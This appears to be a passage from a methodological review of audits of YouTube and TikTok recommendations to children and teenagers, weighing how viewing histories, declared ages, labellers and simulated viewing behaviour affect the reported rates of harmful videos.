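This conclusion is doubtful because the two samples differed in more than viewing history. The API sample started from 208 search terms and the accounts from five. The API sample also used the top four recommendations and counted each video once, whereas the account sample used the top ten and counted repeats. The search terms alone could have made a large difference, since 43% of the accounts' recommendations beside videos about Shia Muslims were hateful, compared with 16% beside videos about Jews. Running the same five searches from an account with no history would have provided a fair comparison.

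Comparisons among the eight accounts are safer. Hateful videos made up 33.9% of recommendations to the accounts with a radical Shia history and 26.3% to those with a moderate Shia history. The radical and moderate Sunni accounts did not differ significantly.

The closest evidence to the toddler walks comes from a later audit of pseudoscience that also used random walks, but with viewing histories. Both studies are included in *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, the doctoral thesis of the toddler study's first author (Papadamou, 2021). *It is just a flu*, which also covers the pseudoscience audit, reports that on every topic except opposition to masks, the profile that had watched pseudoscience received more of it than any other profile. Papadamou did not run the toddler walks with histories, so it is unknown how much the 3.5% would have changed.

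Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), like Liu and colleagues, found that viewing history affected the home page more than the "up next" recommendations. Their paper, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, is the final version of the audit with 100,000 test accounts. Each account watched its political videos for 30 seconds each. The program then recorded the home page and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos, starting from a randomly chosen seed video.

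On the home page, the first video was very right-wing for 65.5% of the accounts with a very right-wing history, 24.1% of those with a centrist one and 6.6% of those with a very left-wing one. The trails differed much less in how many accounts met a problematic channel, meaning one on published lists of conspiratorial, extremist and similar channels. This happened to 40% of the very right-wing accounts and 32% of the centrist ones. (These channels never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations at any step, another case of a low harm rate and a high exposure probability.)

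The seed video explains part of this. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, the earlier version of the audit, compared the political slant of videos recommended to right-wing and centrist accounts on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.21 on the home page but only 0.06 on trails that started from a centrist video. On those trails, the current video limited how much the viewing history could affect the recommendations.

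Lahsaini and colleagues found that watch history did not substantially affect the type of abortion videos that YouTube recommended. They gave four Google accounts histories of 70 to 130 videos, on feminism, anti-feminism, medicine or conspiracy theories, and left two accounts empty. But their program then watched only videos with "abortion" in the title, so all six accounts soon had a history of abortion videos, which may have hidden the effect of the earlier ones. Unexpectedly, the account with a feminist history was more likely to encounter anti-abortion videos, though this could be chance because there was only one account per history.

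Search results varied least. Juneja and colleagues found little or no personalisation in the results for 88 election searches, and Albadi and colleagues found no significant difference between the results of API searches and those of searches made from their accounts. In the toddler study, many of the hits came at the first hop, which may have been the search result itself. If it was, the missing history probably distorts that part of the 3.5% less than the rest. But a child's search for "Elsa" is vaguer than an adult's search for "voter fraud", so YouTube may have more reason to use the history.

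### Children and shared devices in Kyrgyzstan

*Empire Amplifier* is the most recent of these audits and the only one to simulate children with a viewing history. It was published in 2026, but its search terms date from May 2023. It grew out of eight months of fieldwork with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, the capital, where parents worried that YouTube was leading their children to prefer Russian. Of 74 videos the researchers saw children watching, 70 were in Russian.

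The simulated viewers were automated browsers on computers in Kyrgyzstan, without Google accounts. Each browser ran only one session, so no viewing history carried over between sessions. Research assistants watched the 10,741 different videos that YouTube recommended and recorded the language of each.

The first experiment used no viewing histories. The program opened YouTube's home page 232 times in Bishkek and 232 times in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian, and recorded the first six videos. Kyrgyz and Russian videos were about equally common in Bishkek, and the results in Kochkor were not significantly different. An auditor who stopped here would have concluded that YouTube treats the two languages roughly equally.

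The second experiment tested search, again with new viewers. It used 59 search terms that interest children and 85 that interest adults, in their original form and translated into Russian and Kyrgyz. With equal numbers of searches in each language, the children's terms still returned more Russian videos than the adults' terms (an odds ratio of 1.51, where 1 would mean no difference). For words spelled the same in both languages, such as the Cyrillic forms of "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter", the odds of a Russian result were 4.8 times those of a Kyrgyz one.

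In the third experiment, each simulated viewer first watched ten children's or adults' videos, in Kyrgyz or Russian, for about five minutes each. The program then took a random walk of eight steps, either choosing a recommendation or returning to the home page, and recorded six recommendations at each step. Each kind of viewer had 41 to 47 sessions.

| History | Recommendations over the eight steps |
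|---|---|
| Russian children's videos | Mostly Russian throughout |
| Kyrgyz adults' videos | Mostly Kyrgyz throughout |
| Kyrgyz children's videos | Mostly Kyrgyz at first, but more English and wordless videos than Kyrgyz ones by the end |

A history of ten videos influenced the whole session for some simulated viewers, but its effect wore off for the simulated child who had watched Kyrgyz cartoons. Plenty of videos were available, since two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours of children's programmes in Kyrgyz. The effect may have worn off partly because the simulation chose videos at random and added each one to the history. A real child who wanted Kyrgyz cartoons might have kept choosing them.

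*Empire Amplifier* also concludes that this simulated child received fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new viewer did. That comparison is less secure, because the new viewers only opened the home page, while the child browsed for eight steps. It could show the effect of the viewing history only if the new viewers had browsed in the same way.

The most useful result for other audits is that an adult's viewing affected a child's recommendations on a shared device, which was a common arrangement in the families. The program watched ten videos as an adult, paused for five minutes, watched ten more as a child, and then took the eight-step walk. If the adult had watched Kyrgyz videos, the child received more Kyrgyz recommendations at every step than a child with a separate device, even when the child had watched Russian cartoons. For a child who watched Kyrgyz cartoons on a separate device, the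 odds of a Kyrgyz recommendation fell by two thirds between the first step and the last, but they did not fall significantly when the device was shared with an adult who watched Kyrgyz videos.

An adult's viewing history can therefore affect what a child is recommended in a later session. The Kyrgyz parents would welcome this, and the audit recommends sharing devices to get more Kyrgyz videos. But if the adults in a family watch horror films or true crime, the child might get unsuitable recommendations in the same way. *Empire Amplifier* did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a family tablet as a device without a history.

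### The same average can describe very different risks

Suppose a child's average chance of exposure is 3.5% per session. If every child faces that risk, the share exposed at least once in 30 sessions is 1 − 0.965³⁰, or 66%.

Now suppose that 90% of children have histories that lower their risk to 0.5% per session, while the other 10% face a risk of 30.5%. The average is still 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30.5% = 3.5%. But after 30 sessions, only 14% of the low-risk children and practically all of the high-risk children have been exposed, for a total of 23% of all children.

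| After 30 sessions each | Equal risk | Unequal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk per session | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Children exposed at least once | 66% | 23% |
| Exposed sessions per 100 children | 105 | 105 |
| Share of exposed sessions that fall on the highest-risk tenth of children | 10% | 87% |

The high-risk children average about nine exposed sessions each. Someone who knew only the 3.5% and assumed equal risk would overestimate how many children were exposed and greatly underestimate how often the worst affected were exposed. The underestimate is the more serious mistake if repeated exposure does the most damage.

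These calculations assume that a child's sessions are independent, meaning that exposure in one does not change the chance of exposure in another. With an average risk of 3.5%, the share of children ever exposed is then at most 66%, because differences in risk between children can only lower it. The minimum is 3.5%, which would occur if the same few children were exposed in every session and the rest never were. Without independence, the share could reach 100% within 30 sessions if exposures always fell on children who had not been exposed before.

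The example also favours an audit without histories by assuming that it gets the average right. Aggregate recommendations combine the behaviour of all viewers, most of whom may be nothing like the children in question, and are not an average of the lists that individual children receive. The true average for children could be above or below 3.5%, and the range from 3.5% to 66% does not account for that error.

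### Histories that protect and histories that harm

A child who has watched nursery rhymes for months gives YouTube plenty of evidence about what to recommend next. If that history keeps the recommendations close to nursery rhymes, an audit that omits it will overestimate the risk. Suppose the risk is 3.5% in a child's first session and 0.5% in each session after that. Then 17% of children would be exposed within 30 sessions, but an auditor who applied the first-session risk to every session would calculate 66%.

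This protection depends on YouTube distinguishing good children's videos from bad imitations. Because Elsagate videos resembled real cartoons, a history full of Elsa and Spiderman could have made YouTube more likely to recommend the imitations. The protection may also be short-lived, as it was for the Kyrgyz cartoons, although a real child's history is much longer than ten videos.

A viewing history can also raise the risk after a first exposure. A small child may keep watching a frightening video out of fascination, or because they don't know how to leave it, and the recommender may treat the long viewing time as interest. Suppose every child starts with a 0.5% risk of exposure per session, and a first exposure raises it to 30.5% in every later session. After 30 sessions, 14% of children have been exposed, the same share as if the risk had stayed constant, because the increase only affects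 children who have already been exposed. But there are 77 exposed sessions per 100 children instead of 15. An audit that began each session in a fresh browser could estimate the number of exposed children correctly and still miss four fifths of the exposed sessions.

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* argues that audits without viewing histories probably underestimate how often recommendations lead to extreme videos. That is plausible for adults who already watch partisan videos, since their histories make such recommendations more likely. Most toddlers' histories presumably make recommendations of inappropriate videos less likely. The argument applies better to the minority of children who have already watched disturbing videos, and the pseudoscience audit gives some support for it in their case.

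Both effects can occur at once on the same platform, so a result from aggregate recommendations is neither an upper nor a lower bound on a particular child's risk. It doesn't bound the average risk for all children either, unless the auditor has separate evidence about which effect is larger.

### What these audits can still measure

An audit without viewing histories gives a direct estimate for viewers who have none, such as a child using YouTube for the first time on a new tablet, or one using a school or library computer that deletes its cookies after each user. The estimate should also be fairly accurate for a child whose parent has paused the watch and search history, at least if nothing else on the account affects the recommendations. For a shared family device, the auditor would need to simulate the rest of the family's viewing.

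Recommendations collected without a viewing history can also show that a chain of recommendations leads from an ordinary cartoon search to a disturbing video. Because there is no history, YouTube can't attribute the result to the viewer's unusual tastes. A platform could use that result to find and remove the video without knowing how many children would have reached it.

Comparisons are often more reliable than the percentages themselves. If a typical child's viewing history halved both the 3.5% for the sanitised Elsagate terms and the 1.3% for ordinary cartoon terms, the first figure would still be 2.7 times the second. The ratio would change if histories protected children who search for *Tom and Jerry* more than those who search for Elsa and Spiderman. The comparison therefore assumes that histories change both percentages by the same factor, which is a weaker assumption than treating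 3.5% as a child's actual risk.

The same reasoning applies when an auditor repeats the sessions later. A fall in the exposure probability shows that YouTube has become safer for a viewer without a history. Children with a viewing history benefit only if the change also reaches personalised recommendations. A platform that removed inappropriate videos only from the lists shown to new viewers would still do well in this kind of audit.

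Auditors could measure the effect of a viewing history by running sessions in pairs with the same seed, time and choice rule, one in a fresh browser and the other in a browser with a child's typical viewing history. A second fresh browser would show how much two sessions differ by chance. If 3.5% of the fresh sessions reached an inappropriate video, auditors would need about 630 independent sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a history that doubled the risk, and more if the sessions shared seeds. They would need to repeat this for several histories, including one that already contained a few disturbing videos, because a single "typical" history would again hide the high-risk children.

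## What do test accounts registered as minors show?

Unlike a fresh browser, a teenager's account has a declared age, which platforms use to limit what minors see. TikTok, for example, withholds some age-sensitive videos from users aged 13 to 17. To test such limits, auditors open accounts with a declared age of 13 and compare their feeds with those of adult accounts that behave identically. If nothing else differs between the accounts, any difference in their feeds too large to be chance is an effect of the declared age.

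The adult accounts are also useful in their own right, because platforms mostly take a user's word for their age. A 13-year-old who enters an earlier birth year gets the adult feed, so the adult accounts give a better estimate of that child's risk.

Auditors also decide how the accounts behave. An account that only scrolls shows what a new user gets without searching or showing an interest. Adding searches shows what a curious user can find and whether the feed changes afterwards. If an account likes or lingers on every video about a topic, such as dieting, its results describe a viewer who already has that interest.

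Even passive scrolling varies between audits. Eltaher and colleagues' accounts watched each video for about 20 seconds, while the program that Saffari and Pierri used moved on after half a second to a second. Watch time strongly affects TikTok's recommendations, so watching every video for the same time gives TikTok very little information about a user's tastes. A real child lingers on some videos and skips others, even without ever pressing a button.

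### YouTube, TikTok and Instagram at ages 13 and 18

Eltaher and colleagues published the broadest comparison in a journal in March 2026. They opened 20 accounts, declaring an age of 13 for half and 18 for the other half. On each platform, two accounts of each age scrolled passively through 300 short videos. On TikTok and YouTube, another two of each age also searched. All the accounts skipped videos that were not in English.

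YouTube asked for a parent to supervise the 13-year-olds' accounts, and the researchers chose the least restrictive settings. The YouTube results therefore apply to a child whose parents allow nearly everything.

The paper reports that 3,000 videos were analysed, which would be 300 for each combination of platform, age and behaviour. But one of the main results is 8.17%, which would be 24.5 videos out of 300. With two accounts per combination watching 300 videos each, every percentage in the paper corresponds to a whole number of videos out of 600, and the total would be 6,000. The 3,000 may be left over from an earlier design, since the 2025 preprint describes only one account per combination on TikTok and YouTube.

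| Accounts | Harmful videos at age 13 (of 600) | Harmful videos at age 18 (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, passive | 90 (15.0%) | 49 (8.2%) |
| Instagram, passive | 85 (14.2%) | 49 (8.2%) |
| TikTok, passive | 47 (7.8%) | 34 (5.7%) |
| TikTok, with searches | 47 (7.8%) | 28 (4.7%) |
| YouTube, with searches | 48 (8.0%) | 50 (8.3%) |

Eltaher and colleagues conclude that the 13-year-olds' accounts generally encountered harmful videos more often and sooner. Taken at face value, this finding is damning, because the platforms' protections should have the opposite effect.

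Most of these videos were mild. The researchers graded each harmful video as low, medium or high in severity. "Low" typically meant a joke about a sensitive subject, such as a stand-up routine about politics or a parody of a controversial podcaster. "High" included racist abuse and a video of someone boasting about driving drunk. On the passive YouTube accounts, three of the 13-year-olds' videos were graded medium or high, as were three of the 18-year-olds'. Across all three platforms, the breakdown by severity implies about 15 such videos for the younger accounts and 16 for the older ones, out of 1,800 each, so the whole difference between the ages came from low-severity videos.

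Labellers are also most likely to disagree about those videos. Each of four researchers managed a separate set of accounts, and a second person checked a video only if the first had called it harmful. A researcher who readily labelled offensive jokes as harmful could therefore have raised the rate for their own accounts. The second check would have removed some false alarms but could not have caught harmful videos that the first labeller missed.

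The accounts that made searches provide a check, because they scrolled passively through 100 videos before their first search, just as the passive accounts did. On YouTube, 14 of 200 of these early videos (7%) were harmful at age 13, and the same number were harmful at age 18. The passive accounts' gap between 15% and 8.2% does not appear here. Either the gap opens only after the first 100 videos, or it reflects differences between individual accounts.

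Each group had only two accounts, so the differences between groups could well reflect differences between individual accounts. If the 1,200 videos in the YouTube comparison were independent, the 6.8-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of ±3.6 points. But if videos on the same account were even slightly alike (ρ = 0.01), the margin would double to ±7.2 points, and chance could explain the difference. On TikTok, the difference between the passive accounts is within the margin of error even if the videos are independent.

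The times to the first harmful video have the same weakness. On the passive YouTube accounts, the average was 3 minutes 6 seconds at age 13 and 3 minutes 31 seconds at age 18, a difference of about one video. On the 13-year-olds' YouTube accounts that made searches, the average was 1 minute 28 seconds. The paper attributes this shorter time to searching, but these accounts made their first search only after watching 100 videos for 20 seconds each, which takes 33 minutes. The first harmful video appeared long before that, when the passive and searching accounts were still behaving identically, yet the average time for the passive 13-year-olds' accounts was about twice as long.

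The 15% can't be compared directly with the 3.5% from the toddler study to show that teenagers face four times the risk. The 15% is the share of videos that were harmful, while the 3.5% is the chance of meeting an inappropriate video in a ten-video session. If harmful videos were spread at random, a 15% rate would put at least one in about 80% of ten-video sessions. The definitions also differ, because Eltaher and colleagues counted misinformation, spam and offensive jokes, which the toddler study's classifier, trained on frightening cartoons, was not built to detect.

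### TikTok in France, Italy and Sweden

Saffari and Pierri used more accounts, all on TikTok. They set up 36, three for each combination of country (France, Italy and Sweden) and declared age (13, 16, 19 and 40). The accounts scrolled without searching from 30 December 2025 to 11 January 2026, then did both in April 2026. Saffari and Pierri collected 36,971 different videos, but the harm rates come from a sample that Gemini labelled, with about 150 passive-scrolling videos for each combination of country and age.

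During the passive phase, the model classified as harmful 24.5% of the videos shown to accounts registered as 13-year-olds in France, 27.9% in Italy and 23.7% in Sweden. For accounts registered as 19-year-olds, the rates were 22.5%, 48.6% and 38.4%. In Italy and Sweden, the 13-year-old accounts therefore received a smaller share of harmful videos than the 19-year-old accounts, the reverse of what Eltaher and colleagues found.

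Separating what TikTok bans for everyone from what it allows only for adults makes the pattern clearer. These are simple averages of the three countries' rates:

| Declared age | Adults-only content | Content banned for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13% | 13% |
| 16 | 24% | 10% |
| 19 | 30% | 6% |
| 40 | 22% | 8% |

The 13-year-olds' accounts received less than half as much adults-only content as the 19-year-olds' did. An age limit should have this effect, but their rate of 13% is still high for content that TikTok says minors should not see. The 16-year-olds are also minors, yet their accounts received about as much adults-only content as the 40-year-olds' did. In France, unlike in the overall results, the rate was nearly the same at 13 (12.2%) as at 40 (13.4%).

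Banned content was no rarer for the youngest accounts. It was more common in these figures, but that finding is weaker because each single-country percentage has a margin of error of at least several points, and the model's category errors can move videos from one column to the other.

The April sessions cast doubt on the age pattern as a whole. Each session began with ordinary scrolling before any search, so its first videos should resemble those from the passive phase. In Italy they did not:

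| Declared age, Italy | Harmful, winter | Harmful, April, before searching |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 27.9% | 44.2% |
| 16 | 43.0% | 34.4% |
| 19 | 48.6% | 6.9% |
| 40 | 37.2% | 7.5% |

In winter, the 13-year-olds' accounts had the lowest rate of the four ages, and in April they had the highest. The rate for 19-year-olds fell by six sevenths. Sampling error can't explain changes this large. The April searches can't explain them either, because the two youngest ages had high rates on every day of the April test, including the first. Saffari and Pierri analyse the two periods separately because they were months apart. Anyone who had run the test in only one period would have drawn a confident conclusion about age in Italy that the other period contradicted.

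### Searching for harmful material

Each account searched for 21 terms in the local language, three for each of seven kinds of harm. Some were blunt, such as the words for "nudity" and "casino", while others, such as "trend" and "natural disaster", were terms any child could search for while doing homework. Between 35% and 56% of the results were harmful, depending on the country and age, and there were no visible warnings or blocks.

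Accounts registered as age 13 received fewer inappropriate results than those registered as age 40. The rates were 41.5% and 55.6% in France, 43.1% and 49.2% in Italy, and 36.7% and 43.7% in Sweden. Saffari and Pierri write that the 13-year-olds received nearly as much adults-only content as adults when they searched. This is true in Italy and Sweden, but in France the younger accounts received noticeably less (26.7%, compared with 36.3% at age 40).

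A small test in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* suggests that TikTok's search filter protects minors less when they search in Italian than in English. TikTok sometimes blocked the English word "alcohol" for accounts registered to minors in Italy, but the Italian word "alcol" still brought up videos.

When the accounts went back to scrolling, their harm rates returned to within a few points of the earlier level. This is reassuring about a child who makes a few curious searches and moves on. It is weaker evidence about a child who watches the results, likes some of them and comes back the next day, because the program did nothing to signal interest in the videos it found.

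In most groups, search results were more likely to be harmful than feed videos, and Saffari and Pierri conclude that keyword search, not the feed, is the dominant route to harmful content. But the feed supplies far more videos. If a 13-year-old watches 200 feed videos, of which 25% are harmful, and ten search results, of which 40% are, the feed accounts for 50 harmful videos and search for four. Search would dominate only for a child who searched for such content very often.

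Eltaher and colleagues instead measured the harm rate in the feed after searches. Their accounts hovered over the first ten search results, then returned to the feed. They first searched for neutral words such as "football", then for riskier ones such as "fasting" and "fake ID". On YouTube accounts registered as 13-year-olds, the rate was 7% before any search, 6.5% after the neutral searches and 10.5% after the riskier ones. On TikTok, the corresponding rates were 9%, 10% and 4.5%. With 200 videos per figure, these changes are too small and inconsistent to show that searching changed the feed.

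### Why the age comparisons disagree

*Towards an Automated Framework* found almost no effect of registered age. It ran ten TikTok accounts registered as age 13 and ten as just over 18, all in Italy, for four days. Each account watched 88 videos a day in four sessions. GPT-4o classified 2.3% of the videos as harmful on the median youth account and 3.4% on the median adult one. In searches, which used one account of each age, the shares were 27.9% for the youth account and 28.4% for the adult one.

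These figures also show how widely TikTok estimates vary for accounts of the same age that only scroll:

| Audit | Labeller | Harmful at 13 | Harmful at 18 or 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards an Automated Framework* | GPT-4o, descriptions only | 2.3% (median account) | 3.4% (median account) |
| Eltaher and colleagues | People | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Saffari and Pierri | Gemini, frames and text | 24–28% | 23–49% |

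The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, according to research that *Towards an Automated Framework* cites. A 13-year-old who watched that many would see two harmful videos a day by the first estimate, seven by the second and more than twenty by the third. Differences between Italian and English-language feeds could not plausibly explain the whole gap. Much of it must come from differences in the labellers and their definitions, so only comparisons between ages within the same audit are safe.

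Even there, a poor labeller can hide a real difference. Suppose 10% of the videos on adult accounts and 5% of those on children's accounts are harmful, and a model catches half of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the harmless ones. The measured rates will be 14% and 12%, which look almost equal even though the true rate for adults is double the children's. A labeller with the same error rates for both groups multiplies the true difference by J, which is 0.4 here.

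This may have happened in the Italian audit. Hand labelling found 26 harmful videos among 50 from adult accounts and 15 among 50 from youth accounts. Half the videos in each group came from searches. The sample is small, but a gap this wide would be unusual if the true rates were equal. The hand labels suggest that TikTok protected the younger accounts to some degree, although the study's main conclusion, based on GPT-4o's reading of descriptions, is that the two kinds of account differed little.

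Variation between accounts also makes differences between ages hard to detect. The two unusual youth accounts were at about 14% and 25%. If the other eight were near the median, the standard deviation between accounts would be nearly eight percentage points. An audit would then need almost 40 accounts of each age to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, but the audits described here used between two and ten.

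The results do not support the claim that platforms show minors more harmful content than adults. The best evidence for it is the YouTube and Instagram result from Eltaher and colleagues, which depends on two accounts per group and on low-severity videos. There is moderate evidence that TikTok shows 13-year-olds less adults-only content. Nobody has shown that a declared age of 13 reduces exposure to content that TikTok bans for everyone. A reduction would be surprising, since TikTok is supposed to remove that content anyway.

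The lack of a clear difference on YouTube is unsurprising, because the least restrictive supervised account excludes videos marked 18+ and some others, and an ordinary feed of short videos may contain few of those anyway. A comparison with the stricter settings would be more useful to parents, because they would learn what they gain by choosing one.

### TikTok for under-13s

Declaring an age below 13 makes a much larger difference on TikTok in the United States. The app sends anyone who enters such an age to a separate version called the "Under 13 Experience". Children there can like or report videos, but they can't search, comment, send messages or post publicly. TikTok says an outside partner helps select the videos.

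Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025), in *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, audited this version. They collected 1,471 views of 485 different videos from 19 accounts, and two researchers labelled the videos by hand. Nine were inappropriate, meaning they contained sexual, violent, obscene, frightening or otherwise mature material. Those nine accounted for 15 of the views, a harm rate of 1%. Most of the problems were sexual or profane song lyrics, and one video had sexually explicit text on the screen.

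The audit also gives a direct estimate of the chance of exposure. Eighteen of the accounts each watched about 50 videos, which would take about 25 minutes at the average video length, and seven (39%) were each shown one inappropriate video. A harm rate of 1% would give almost the same percentage. But the accounts ran simultaneously in groups of three, and at least half of the videos in a group were the same. The seven hits fell in three of the six groups, so they are closer to three independent observations than to seven.

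Accounts with declared ages of 3, 7 and 11 received similar kinds of videos within this version, but with about 50 videos per account, Figueira and colleagues could have detected only a large difference.

Figueira and colleagues' main complaint is that the videos were dull for children. They judged 83% of them not to be directed at children, and the most common category was nature. They also kept seeing the same videos. They argue that a bored child may move to ordinary TikTok by entering a false birth date, and there find plenty of *Peppa Pig* and *Minecraft* along with the rest of the platform's videos. This is plausible, and the 1% figure would not apply to a child who did so, but the researchers didn't study any children, so it is unknown how many leave.

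### What the unsafe videos contain

Parents can't learn from a harm rate what kind of video to expect. Xue and colleagues provide the most detail on this, using short videos that Hilbert and colleagues collected for an audit in April and May 2023. The audit used 396 profiles, some of which posed as 16-year-olds struggling with their mental health. It had no adult profiles, so its data can't be used to compare minors' feeds with adults'.

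Of the captions on videos that coders marked as problematic, 54% belonged to a group dominated by promotion for influencers and celebrities, often with sexual content. Another 21% concerned crime, violence or trauma, 16% were offensive humour, and the rest were mostly pranks and games. Frightening material made up 54% of the mentally distressing videos.

This material is mostly ordinary adult entertainment and advertising that reaches younger viewers. Very little of it resembles the disguised cartoons that worried parents in 2017. A platform can't remove it by looking for bad actors who target children, because most of the people who made it probably weren't thinking about children.

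Coders labelled 719 videos as aimed at children, and 259 of those (36%) as also problematic or distressing. A video received either label if even one coder marked it, so both counts would probably be lower if a majority had to agree.

Distressing videos had fewer views and likes than other videos, and videos for children had more. This is weak evidence against the idea that recommenders favour disturbing material because it attracts the most attention. The evidence is weak because views and likes come from the whole audience, most of whom are not children, and because a child may keep watching a frightening video without clicking "like".

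### Accounts that simulate an interest

According to Figueira and colleagues, Hilbert and colleagues also found that TikTok recommended more children's videos to accounts that behaved like children. An account's behaviour can therefore change its feed even when its declared age stays the same. Campaign groups use this effect to find out what happens when a teenager shows an interest in dieting, self-harm or their appearance.

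In its 2022 TikTok test, CCDH registered its eight accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. Half of them had "loseweight" in their usernames, to represent a vulnerable teenager.

The best-known result is that TikTok showed test accounts content about body image or mental health every 39 seconds. Good Morning America reported this under the headline *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims*, but a video about body image may be harmful, helpful or neither. The accounts also liked every such video they saw, so the figure mostly shows that TikTok gives people more of what they like.

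*The Looks Trap* is a 2026 investigation of TikTok by CCDH, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys interested in "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of a better appearance, sometimes through extreme diets, drugs or changes to the body. *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, CCDH's appeal to write to Congress, gives the main results. One account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. Each of these times is for a single account and was chosen because it was short, and the appeal does not give the total number of accounts.

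Its other two figures are more informative. The researchers judged that, by the second hour, one in four recommended posts contained material that broke TikTok's own rules. This is a harm rate based on a definition TikTok has already accepted. If this rate is typical of accounts with this interest, TikTok is failing to enforce its rules where they matter most.

The researchers then simulated worsening anxiety about the body, and the accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations. Readers need the starting level to interpret this ratio, because an increase from 0.1% to 1.9% of the feed would be a very different experience from one from 2% to 38%, though both are 19-fold. To attribute the increase to the simulated anxiety, the researchers would also need parallel accounts that kept up their earlier behavior, because a feed can change over two hours anyway.

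CCDH also tested YouTube in 2026, according to GeekWeek's *Badacze alarmują*, which cites a BBC story. Researchers created a profile of a 13-year-old girl in the United Kingdom, watched a few videos about diets and body shape, and examined the next 100 "up next" recommendations. One in ten promoted dangerous eating behaviour, for example by idealising extreme thinness or encouraging drastic calorie cuts. In a similar test two years earlier, one in four did.

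If the two tests used the same procedure and definition, the fall is probably real, since 100 independent videos would give a margin of error of about ±10 points on the 15-point difference. The cause is less clear. GeekWeek links the fall to the UK's Online Safety Act, which since July 2025 has required platforms to protect under-18s from such content, but it also reports that tests in the United States and the European Union gave similar results. If the share was also about a tenth there, YouTube may have made the same change everywhere, whether because of the British law or for other reasons.

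Eltaher and colleagues report that Amnesty International's 2023 investigation of TikTok used 40 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds, in addition to its three hand-run accounts. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to the automated accounts that expressed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful. This result should not be compared with Eltaher and colleagues' own figure of 7.8% for TikTok, because an account that expresses an interest is not watching passively, although they list the test among studies of passive watching. Saffari and Pierri cite this investigation and a further one by Amnesty in 2025 for the finding that content about self-harm and suicidal thoughts reached new teenage accounts within hours.

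### From an interested child to the average child

Each of these campaign tests measures the risk to a child who behaves in a particular way. Estimating the average child's risk would also require knowing how many children behave that way and what the others see.

Suppose 5% of 13-year-olds seek out videos about mental illness, and as a result half the videos in their feeds are harmful, compared with 2% for everyone else. The average share of harmful videos is then 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2%, or 4.4%. Quoting 50% as the risk to 13-year-olds would overstate the average more than tenfold. But quoting only the average would hide the fact that the small group receives 57% of all the harmful videos.

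For a parent whose child already has an eating disorder, the conditional figure is the relevant one. The main doubt is whether the test accounts exaggerate a real teenager's interest. A teenager who worries about weight probably also watches football, music and jokes, and TikTok will respond to those too. An account that likes everything on one subject and skips the rest probably gets a more concentrated feed than most real teenagers would.

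Saffari and Pierri describe their results as upper bounds on what TikTok can serve under simple rules of behaviour. That is doubtful for their passive accounts, because the campaign tests suggest that a viewer who shows an interest can receive a much higher share of a particular kind of harmful video than one who shows none.

*AutoLike* (2025), by Le and colleagues, comes closer to an upper bound on a child's chance of being led to inappropriate videos. The program searches for actions that bring a chosen topic into a feed, whereas other auditors decide in advance how an account will behave. If the search succeeds, it shows that some sequence of actions leads to the topic, which is useful to a platform that wants to prevent this, but it doesn't show that any child would perform that sequence.

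The highest result in a search of this kind is also partly luck. Suppose an auditor tests 20 behaviours, checking 100 recommended videos for each, and the true rate of harmful videos is 10% for all of them. The highest of the 20 results will still be about 16% on average. The auditor can correct for this by repeating the behaviour that scored highest on new accounts and reporting only the result from those accounts.

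## Do simulated viewers choose videos as children do?

A program that picks recommendations at random is as likely to choose a disturbing video as a nursery rhyme when both are recommended, and one that always takes the top recommendation has no preferences either. People mostly pick what appeals to them, so what they see depends on their own choices as well as on the platform. Picking at random therefore overstates the risk for children who avoid inappropriate videos and understates it for children who are attracted to them.

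A child's chance of exposure can depend heavily on how the child chooses videos. Suppose 0.35% of recommendations lead to inappropriate videos. A simulated viewer who makes ten random clicks then has about a 3.4% chance of exposure. That chance falls to about 0.35% for a child who is a tenth as likely to pick an inappropriate video as any other on the list, and rises to about 10% for one who is three times as likely.

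Most research on this objection concerns adults and politics.

### The amplification paradox

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) presents a small simulation in which two seemingly conflicting findings about YouTube both hold for the same recommender. Test accounts that blindly follow recommendations get increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But records of real people's browsing suggest that recommendations are not the main way they reach extreme videos, and that many people reach them from other websites.

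The simulation has 600 viewers, ordered from left-wing to right-wing, and 600 videos: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centrist, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each video has a utility for each viewer, a number that measures how much it appeals to them. Centrist videos appeal to a wide range of viewers. Far-right videos appeal mainly to a small group, with about four fifths of their total utility going to the most right-wing tenth of viewers.

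The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which means that it suggests what similar viewers have watched:

1. It compares a viewer's history with everyone else's and finds the ten most similar viewers.
2. It scores each video the viewer hasn't seen. The score is the summed similarity of those of the ten who watched the video, divided by the summed similarity of all ten.
3. It offers the viewer 20 unseen videos.

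With only three similar viewers, whose similarities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a video that the first and third had watched would score 0.7.

The simulated viewers first build histories by choosing about 60 videos each according to their preferences. A new viewer then arrives with one video in their history. In one version of the simulation, this viewer picks at random from the 20 recommendations. In the other, the chance of picking a video is proportional to its utility.

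When the new viewers chose at random, far-left and far-right videos became more common in their recommendations, whatever kind of video they started with. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share rose from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the twentieth. When the new viewers followed their preferences, those who started in the centre were rarely offered extreme videos and rarely chose them. Even viewers with extreme tastes watched extreme videos no more often than they would have if they had picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

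This is probably because fans of a niche topic watch many of the same few videos. Once a random viewer has clicked on some of these, the recommender treats the fans as similar viewers and offers more of what they like. A viewer who ignores the niche videos keeps a history similar to most other viewers'.

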